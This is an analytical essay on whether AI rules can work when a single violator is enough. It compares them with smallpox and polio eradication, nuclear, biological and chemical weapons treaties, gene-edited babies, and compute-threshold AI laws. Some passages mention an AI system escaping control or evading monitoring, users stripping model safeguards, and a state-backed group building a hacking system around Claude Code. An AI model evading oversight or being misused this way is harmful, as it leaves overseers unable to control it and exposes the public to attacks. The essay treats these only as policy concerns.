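
The closest match in computing is a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. If enough owners patch the flaw it uses, each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average and the worm dies out, even though many machines remain unprotected. An AI-driven worm that kept finding new flaws would be like a disease with a very poor vaccine. If each patch stopped only half of its attacks, and each infected machine would otherwise infect more than two others, the worm would keep spreading even if every owner installed the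 patch.

### Control and eradication

Most vaccination programmes aim to control a disease, which means keeping cases down to a tolerable level for as long as the programme lasts. Eradication means ending infection everywhere for good, so that people can stop vaccinating. It fails if a single chain of infection survives, which makes it a weakest-link problem.

The World Health Organization's smallpox strategy relied on vaccinating 80 percent of people, according to *Global control of COVID-19*. That wasn't enough in crowded parts of South Asia, where health workers had to search for each outbreak and vaccinate the people around every case. The last naturally acquired case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

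In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, developed smallpox. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, but investigators never settled how it had reached her. Parker died in September. Her mother also caught smallpox but survived, and health officials stopped the outbreak by isolating and vaccinating the two women's contacts. Governments later agreed to keep the virus in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

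The Birmingham leak happened in one of the few places that still had the smallpox virus. It killed one person but did not cause the disease to spread again. Officials had a vaccine and could find the people at risk. A similar leak today could be worse, because countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination after eradication and most people now have no immunity. AI rules that depend on nobody ever having a dangerous model could leave people similarly unprotected if governments neglect other defences.

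Polio paralysed about 350,000 people a year when the eradication campaign began in 1988. Wild poliovirus now persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which recorded 99 cases between them in 2024. Reducing cases by more than 99.9 percent is an enormous success in controlling the disease, but the goal was to eradicate it by 2000. Every other country still has to vaccinate because travellers can bring the virus back. In 2022, Malawi reported its first case in 30 years, caused by a strain from Pakistan.

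Most cyberattacks, AI-assisted fraud and accidents of limited size resemble diseases that are controlled but not eradicated, so regulation can do a great deal of good without stopping every violator. The same is true of an engineered pathogen if most people's compliance after its release is enough to contain it.

Prevention resembles disease eradication when a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, as with a pathogen that nothing can contain, a permanent loss of control over an AI system, or the spread of a dangerous model.

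Eradicating a model would probably be harder than eradicating smallpox. Smallpox caused a visible rash and had no animal hosts, whereas a copy of a model can sit unnoticed on a hard drive for years.

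## Weapons treaties and research bans that were broken

Like a copy of an AI model on a hard drive, a weapons laboratory disguised as a vaccine plant is hard to find. Governments have tried for decades to stop the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but member states have broken all three of the main treaties. A researcher has also broken the rules against making gene-edited babies. So far, none of these breaches has killed nearly as many people as the weapons could, though it is hard to say how much the rules helped prevent that.

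### Nine nuclear states

During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). In March 1963, he said he feared there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). At the start of 2026, nine countries had nuclear weapons, with about 12,187 warheads in total, according to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm.

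The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology.

Sokolski (2021) writes that the number of nuclear-armed states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has grown from zero to four since it took effect in 1970: Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. (Historians generally think Israel had a bomb before 1970.) Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it. North Korea is the only country that joined, cheated and ended up with nuclear weapons.

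### A scarce material

The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the explosive material. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same, so engineers must separate the two by their slight difference in weight. They turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, each of which raises the share of uranium-235 a little. Reaching the roughly 90 percent that bomb designers prefer usually takes thousands of centrifuges. The alternative is plutonium, which requires a reactor and a plant to extract it from the used fuel.

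This is the clearest example of denial. No terrorist group or other private organisation is known to have had a nuclear bomb, although Aum Shinrikyo and others wanted one. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) lists further obstacles, including precision manufacturing, testing and delivering the weapon.

Keeping bomb material from others depends heavily on governments guarding their own stocks. The world holds about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, by SIPRI's figures, and only about 10 tonnes are under international safeguards or monitoring. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the total is enough for tens of thousands. Thieves have occasionally taken some. In 1994 Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms in Prague, about a tenth of what a bomb would need.

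Nuclear knowledge has leaked much further than nuclear material. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he worked in the early 1970s, and used them to build up Pakistan's nuclear programme. From the late 1980s his network of suppliers sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Libya also received drawings of a bomb.

Western intelligence agencies infiltrated Khan's network, and in October 2003 the authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later. Pakistan's president pardoned him, so his case can't have deterred many people. But after years of buying, Libya had the money, the designs and many of the parts, and it still hadn't built a working plant or enriched enough uranium for a bomb.

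### Inspection and its limits

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in from 1992. The inspectors' samples soon indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994. That deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads. Inspectors had caught the breach early, and governments then delayed the programme for about eight years but couldn't agree on how to end it.

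Inspectors can also miss a breach. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a large secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and places. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003 (Associated Press, 2025), but Iran has always called its nuclear work peaceful. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged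 all three enrichment plants then known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

The attacks also ended most of the inspections. The IAEA withdrew its staff for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran agreed new procedures with the agency in September 2025 but cancelled them in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. The three countries reached a ceasefire on April 8, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), but talks on the nuclear programme missed their August deadline. In early December, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that President Trump thought renewed Israeli strikes "would make sense".

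Just before the first attack, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. It contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs, which matches the estimate the IAEA's director gave the Associated Press. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the stockpile, but they have seen none of it since, and the IAEA says it can't give any information on its size or location.

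Inspectors don't know the exact location of an Iranian enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA about the plant one day before the bombing began, and inspectors have never been inside. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. In November, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the site.

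Force can therefore help deny a country the means to make a weapon while undermining inspection. With its known plants in ruins, Iran would probably find it much harder to enrich more uranium on a large scale. But the uranium it already had is the most dangerous part of the programme, and nobody outside the country can now account for it. SIPRI considers the 2025 attacks severely damaging to the nonproliferation regime for this reason, and because they exposed states without nuclear weapons to attack by states that have them. Other governments could conclude that they need a bomb to be safe. Tiền Phong's *Thổ Nhĩ Kỳ cáo buộc Israel cản trở giải quyết bất đồng* reports that Iran's foreign minister said in December 2026 that the country was not considering leaving the NPT, although membership had not protected its nuclear sites.

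### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then broke it. In the early 1970s its government set up Biopreparat, an organisation whose civilian work on medicines and vaccines hid weapons research. The whole weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

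In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the facility but couldn't prove it, because the Biological Weapons Convention provides for no inspectors. The outside world learned the real extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, about two decades after it began to expand.

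In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), Trager argues that the biological and chemical conventions matter even though states have violated them. Hardly any state now claims to have biological weapons, and scientists can't admit to working on them. He thinks this has probably reduced the weapons' effect on world affairs a great deal.

The Soviet case supports only part of this. The treaty drove the programme into hiding, but the programme grew after the Soviet Union signed. Secrecy still had disadvantages. A government can't frighten an enemy with a weapon it denies having, and its scientists can't publish or recruit openly. Anyone who knows the secret may also reveal it, as Pasechnik did. These disadvantages probably matter more to a small group or a poor country than to a superpower with closed cities and a large secret police force.

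The convention still has no effective way to check whether members comply, and Shaw and colleagues expect this gap to matter far more as AI makes biological design easier. Its 190 members ended 2025 in procedural deadlock over how to strengthen it, SIPRI reports.

### Syria after 2013

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria joined in 2013, shortly after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country in response. The Syrian government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, which other countries helped to remove and destroy.

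By 2016 Syria's declared chemical weapons programme seemed to be gone. According to SIPRI, OPCW investigators later established that Syria had lied about it and had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and chlorine killed 43 people in Douma a year later.

Access to chlorine is hard to deny because people need it to purify water. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its use as a weapon but can't eliminate it. Sarin has no such everyday use, so inspectors could have destroyed Syria's entire stock if Syria had declared it honestly.

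The response to these breaches was slow and divided. Russia blocked the renewal of a UN investigation in 2017. The United States bombed Syrian military targets after both attacks, and the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Despite these measures, the government stayed out of compliance for a decade, until it fell. In 2025, a new government promised to help dismantle what was left of the chemical weapons program.

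Even so, the 1,300 tonnes were gone, and neither the old government nor the rebel and jihadist groups that overran its bases could use them. No confirmed attack after 2013 killed as many people as the one in Ghouta. The smaller stockpile may explain this, but so may the threat of American strikes. In 2023, the OPCW finished overseeing the destruction of all declared chemical weapons worldwide, even though one member was openly defying the ban.

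### Gene-edited babies

The rules on editing human embryos are a useful comparison because very little kept the necessary tools out of people's reach. CRISPR, the usual gene-editing tool, is cheap, and many fertility clinics and laboratories have the other equipment. Editing embryos, which scientists call germline editing, could not kill people on the scale of a nuclear weapon, but the changes can pass to all later generations. Before 2018, many countries banned starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and official guidelines in China forbade it. In 2015, an international summit of scientists called it irresponsible unless the questions of safety and public consent were resolved first.

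In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos edited to resist HIV. A journalist at MIT Technology Review had just found the project in a public registry of clinical trials. Chinese investigators concluded that he had forged ethics documents and evaded supervision. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and officials confirmed that a third edited baby had been born.

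The breach led to tighter rules, as thalidomide had. China changed its criminal code to cover implanting edited embryos. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to make edited babies too, but Russia's health ministry called the plan premature. By 2025 nobody had confirmed the birth of a fourth edited child, although the American company Preventive had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

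One determined person broke the rule against creating gene-edited babies, and no wave of imitators followed. Three such children in seven years is a good record for that rule, but a similar record would be disastrous for a rule on pathogens that could kill millions.

### What would have happened anyway

The gap between the 20 or 25 nuclear states Kennedy feared and today's nine is a poor measure of the NPT's success. His first forecast had already failed by the end of 1964, when there were five nuclear powers and the treaty didn't yet exist. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed forecasts made since the start of the Cold War and found most too pessimistic. *Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) questions the assumption, shared by optimists and pessimists, that some law of history makes the number of nuclear states rise over time. If most countries never badly wanted a bomb,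 the treaty prevented less proliferation than it seems to have.

India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only UN members that have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons. Of the more than 180 countries that joined and promised not to acquire them, only North Korea has any. The treaty can't have caused all of this difference, because countries that wanted a bomb had a good reason to stay out.

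The treaty also worked alongside other pressures. CSIS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* credits treaties together with American promises to defend allies and penalties for governments caught trying to build a bomb. South Korea gave up a secret programme in the 1970s mainly because the United States, its protector, threatened to withdraw support. The treaty still helped, because it gave inspectors a right to look and set agreed rules that governments could punish others for breaking.

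Trager notes that some critics argue the nuclear regime made things worse, because sharing peaceful nuclear technology, which is part of the NPT's bargain, led some states to develop weapons they wouldn't otherwise have developed. He also says nobody can know with much certainty what biological weapons states would have built without a convention. He suspects they would have used such weapons more, since some leaders are willing to shock and intimidate both their rivals and their own people.

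The strongest evidence comes from cases where we can trace what each measure did. Investigators intercepted Libya's centrifuge parts, inspectors oversaw the destruction of Syria's declared chemical weapons stockpile, and the 1994 deal shut down North Korea's reactor for years. Each measure clearly removed or delayed some capacity for harm. The total effect of such measures on the number of nuclear states is much less certain, though it seems unlikely to be zero.

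CNAS, an American think tank, judged in June 2026 that efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons had been relatively successful, but that record may get worse because the treaties are under strain. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, and that year's conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, according to Shaw and colleagues.

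### Uranium and chips

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the experience with nuclear weapons applies poorly to AI. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military force. They write that this effort was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are public and rival states can match the leading models within months. A regime that relies on a single bottleneck could also fail suddenly if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

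In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) reached a similar view after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open-weight model. Once people can run such a model on their own hardware, its developer can't see misuse or enforce safeguards. Pan and Cheng would treat the danger more like pollution and tax AI products according to how much each adds to the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

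Others see advanced chips as the closest equivalent to enriched uranium, which is why *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes tracking them. Their supply is in some ways more concentrated than uranium's. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Frontier developers train a model on tens of thousands of chips or more, in data centres that are hard to hide because they are so large and use so much power. DeepSeek reported using about 2,000 Nvidia chips to train the model behind its breakthrough. That was few by the standards of the leading companies, but far more than a typical criminal could assemble unnoticed.

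| | Highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | About 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb, set largely by physics | Falls as training methods improve |
| Product | One bomb, which uses up the material | A model that anyone with the file can copy, and chips ready for the next one |
| Civilian uses | Few | Very many |
| Signs of misuse | Inspectors can detect traces of enrichment | Chips look the same whatever they are computing |
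| Useful life | Hundreds of millions of years | A few years |

Chips have the advantage only in the last row. A state that has stolen enough uranium for a bomb can keep it indefinitely, while a developer cut off from new chips steadily falls behind its rivals.

For the single-violator argument, the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a model can be copied. Iran could make only as many bombs as its uranium allowed, but a developer that published one dangerous model could supply everyone in the world who had the hardware to run it. Controls on chips can limit who trains frontier models, but they do much less once a model is public. Regulating AI is then more like regulating gene editing or chlorine, where the means are common and a regime has to rely on stigma, detection and punishment.

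For biological attacks, though, a regime can also control made-to-order DNA, and Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of those orders. Like controls on uranium, this would restrict a material needed for the weapon, instead of restricting the model. Screening would not help if a developer lost control of an AI system, because the danger would come from the model itself.

AI is also difficult to inspect. Shaw and colleagues note that traditional treaties limit things states can define and monitor, whereas AI's most important effects may come through the systems it changes. They also cite research suggesting that restraint is harder when military and civilian uses look alike.

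Nuclear negotiators once dealt with the problem of hard-to-detect violations by banning only what they could observe. In early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on banning all nuclear tests differed only on how many inspections each side would allow on its territory every year, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept up to three, while the Americans wanted at least seven. They failed to agree, and that summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but left underground tests legal. An AI agreement could similarly cover the largest data centres and leave out smaller ones. It would miss any dangerous work that people could do in the smaller ones, and more of that work would become possible there as training became cheaper.

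Governments may not want even that much. Trager thinks the bans on biological and chemical weapons were easier to reach because some powerful countries considered these weapons less effective than others they had. By contrast, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) emphasise in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. It will be hard to stigmatise a product that companies sell for everyday work, although particular uses, such as designing a pathogen, could still carry a stigma.

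The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not require the strongest states to give up their weapons first. Trager suggests a similar bargain for autonomous weapons that would let a few states keep the technology, giving them a reason to stop others from getting it. If the United States and China both feared that smaller actors would misuse frontier models, they might accept such a bargain for AI. It would leave the risks from their own models in place, just as the NPT left thousands of warheads with the countries that wrote it.

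## Blunt rules for AI, whom they reach and whom they miss

No treaty limits who may build a frontier model. The main laws on these models come from the European Union and two US states, and all three apply to models based largely on how many arithmetic operations went into training. Like Utah's blood alcohol limit, these are blunt rules. They are easy to apply, but the number of operations is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

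### Why lawmakers count operations

A numerical threshold leaves much less to argue about than a rule against unreasonable risks. A rule of that kind would force regulators to argue case by case about what is reasonable, with companies that know far more about the models than they do. A driver over Utah's blood alcohol limit can't escape conviction by showing that they drive well after drinking, and a developer over California's training compute threshold can't escape coverage by insisting that its model is harmless. Developers can also estimate their training compute before they start, so they know whether the law will apply.

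For the usual kind of language model, training takes roughly

*C* = 6*ND*

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶. For a sense of scale, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each managing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach the EU's figure and 290 days to reach California's.

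*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends these thresholds as a first filter. Crossing one should lead to notification and closer testing, and the test results should then help decide which precautions a developer has to take. Supporters of the thresholds don't claim that the compute count measures danger.

Even as a filter, a threshold will catch harmless models and miss harmful ones. Suppose there are 200 models, ten of them dangerous. A high threshold covers 20 models, including six dangerous ones, and a lower threshold covers 100, including nine. Lowering the threshold therefore adds three dangerous models and 77 harmless ones, and still misses one dangerous model. If it costs $1 million to examine a model, the change costs $80 million, or about $27 million for each extra dangerous model. The change is worthwhile if examining a dangerous model prevents more than that amount of harm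 on average.

### What the three laws require

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by simulated attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold if they pose a systemic risk, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

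California's Senate Bill 53 has two tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it at or before release and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they will manage catastrophic risks. They must review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. They must also report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and protect whistleblowers, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025).

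New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Legislators then replaced much of the text with California's, including the definition of which models the law covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The largest remaining difference for developers is that they must report incidents within 72 hours in New York but have 15 days in California, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. California shortens this to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's new office can also write further rules.

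| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for the strictest duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
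| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Before the final amendment, New York's fines were set at $10 million and $30 million, Morrison Foerster reports. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.005 percent of revenue, while the EU's is $600 million. Fines for several violations can add up, and a public lawsuit could hurt a company more than the fine. Still, the American fines alone would do little to deter a company that expected to gain much from a breach.

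Enforcement has barely begun. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under Senate Bill 53, and he sued OpenAI under a different law. The European Commission has not yet decided whether to open formal investigations.

California can also fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, so the effect of this rule depends largely on what developers commit to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to show that they have broken a commitment. A few measured their risks relative to competitors', so they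 could all become less careful together without any of them breaking a commitment.

The scores reflect what companies wrote, and some may be more careful in practice. The benchmark was also demanding, since aviation has had decades to develop its standards. But a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could have promised far more without inventing anything. A law that fines companies for breaking their own promises may encourage vague ones, because prosecutors can use each specific promise against them. The EU has less of this problem because developers who sign its code of practice have to supply a framework that meets criteria set by others.

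### Frontier models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed this to rapid improvements in training methods. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

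The threshold is meant to identify the most capable models, but it misses many of them. A company with a single model above the line still counts as a frontier developer in California, and according to a reply to backslashN, Anthropic's wording doesn't rule out that its largest models used more computing power. But the main duties concern the models above the line. A developer could follow the law fully and still release a very capable model without the report required for a larger one.

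Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would miss some capable models if lawmakers used no other test, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's bill, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, combined with a test of company size. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules only to developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks it trains its models more efficiently. Companies often favour rules that burden their rivals, so one expected to burden its proposer deserves somewhat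 more credit, although the size test would also exempt small competitors.

From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in the state's AI law, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Legislators would then have to pass any change, which could easily take another year.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits to a different number, pretraining loss, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss is a model's average error at predicting text, which it learns to do before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it leaves out reinforcement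 learning.

Anthropic's figures support this objection. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on loss would have missed nearly all the progress in that time. It could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may bring its own safety problems.

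Anthropic would rather combine several tests, including what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributed to building the next system. These tests measure the danger more directly, but they are expensive to run and easy to dispute, which is why lawmakers turned to counting operations. The sensible compromise is probably to keep an inexpensive threshold, set it low, and use better tests to exempt the harmless models it catches.

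### Voluntary agreements in Washington and Paris

Two voluntary agreements from autumn 2026 cover some of the same companies. On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Zvi that laboratories agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices for safety. Reuters reported in December that six American companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

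On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The technology site The Next Web reported that the text contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

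Agreements like these can't stop a company that refuses to join, and the companies that join are likely to be the more careful ones. But voluntary promises sometimes become law. The safety frameworks California now requires began as commitments companies made around a 2024 summit in Seoul. If the auditors hired under the Accord work out how to check a laboratory's safety controls, legislators could later require the same checks.

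### Who escapes

**Open-weight models.** If the model and the company are large enough, the developer of an open-weight model has to obey the same laws as any other developer, but those laws don't impose the same duties on people who download the model. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, and *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian, December 2026) says that evaluations over the previous year consistently placed Chinese models months behind American ones. Benchmarks can't show exactly how soon a specific dangerous ability will reach the public, but the delay is much more likely to be months than decades.

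World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as governing open-source AI or reporting incidents. The countries aren't a representative sample, and the review relied on public documents, so it may have missed some arrangements.

**Developers abroad.** New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it formally covers a foreign company with customers there, but collecting a fine from a company without American offices or assets would be much harder. A foreign developer that only publishes a model may also earn too little to meet the revenue test. CSIS notes that California and New York impose duties only on developers, while an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that supply computing power.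 That duty could have reached a foreign developer who rented American chips.

**People who adapt or combine models.** A law that tests a model before release assumes that its abilities won't change much afterwards. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three ways in which users can make a model more capable without training a better one:

- Inference gain: letting the model spend more computing power on each question. With one such technique, a small open-weight model in Alibaba's Qwen family matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
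- Systems gain: connecting the model to tools, or to other copies of itself. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent to find a previously unknown flaw in real software.
- Asset gain: adding something the developer never had, such as secret data on pathogens. The right specialised data can sometimes improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training would.

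These methods are cheap compared with training a frontier model, and once someone publishes how to build a good system, others can copy it. In autumn 2025 a group backed by the Chinese state built an elaborate hacking system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The group's members were users, so laws on developers did not apply to them.

EU law does cover some people who modify models. Under the Commission's guidelines, they usually take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Someone who adapts a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations could use almost 10²⁵ more before those duties applied, and removing a model's safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of that.

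Goemans and colleagues would add rules for AI agents, cloud providers, whole companies and the systems people build around models. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which might gain if regulators paid more attention to its customers. But the researchers also say that rules on models remain necessary, and their examples of users getting unexpected abilities out of models are hard to dismiss.

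The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but some buyers there get them through smugglers. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. Even the lowest estimate is about five times the number that DeepSeek reported using for its breakthrough model. Developers may also be able to rent computing power instead of smuggling chips. The leading American laboratories together probably hold less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and many of the other owners rent theirs out.

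Someone whom one law doesn't cover may still be subject to others. A terrorist who uses an open-weight model, for example, is still committing crimes and may need to buy DNA from a company that checks orders. But each of these four groups could obtain a dangerous model without breaking any of the three main AI laws, so stricter enforcement of those laws wouldn't stop them.

### The plan to keep dangerous AI from spreading

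*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, addresses several of these gaps and treats states and terrorists separately. States can deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give one of them dominance, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments should keep the means out of their hands. Hendrycks and colleagues propose three ways to do this.

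The first rule is to track advanced chips. Anyone selling them would need a licence that named the chips and the buyer, and owners would have to report resales. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. If a company in Singapore bought chips legally and sent them on to China, the inspectors would find them missing. Chips could also determine which country they are in by measuring how long signals take to reach them from known points, and could shut down if someone moved them.

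Developers would be responsible for the other two parts, securing models' weights and building in safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues don't promise that any of these measures will be perfect. They say, for example, that the features built into chips would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work but could not replace export controls. Their plan is a form of denial that aims to make violations rarer.

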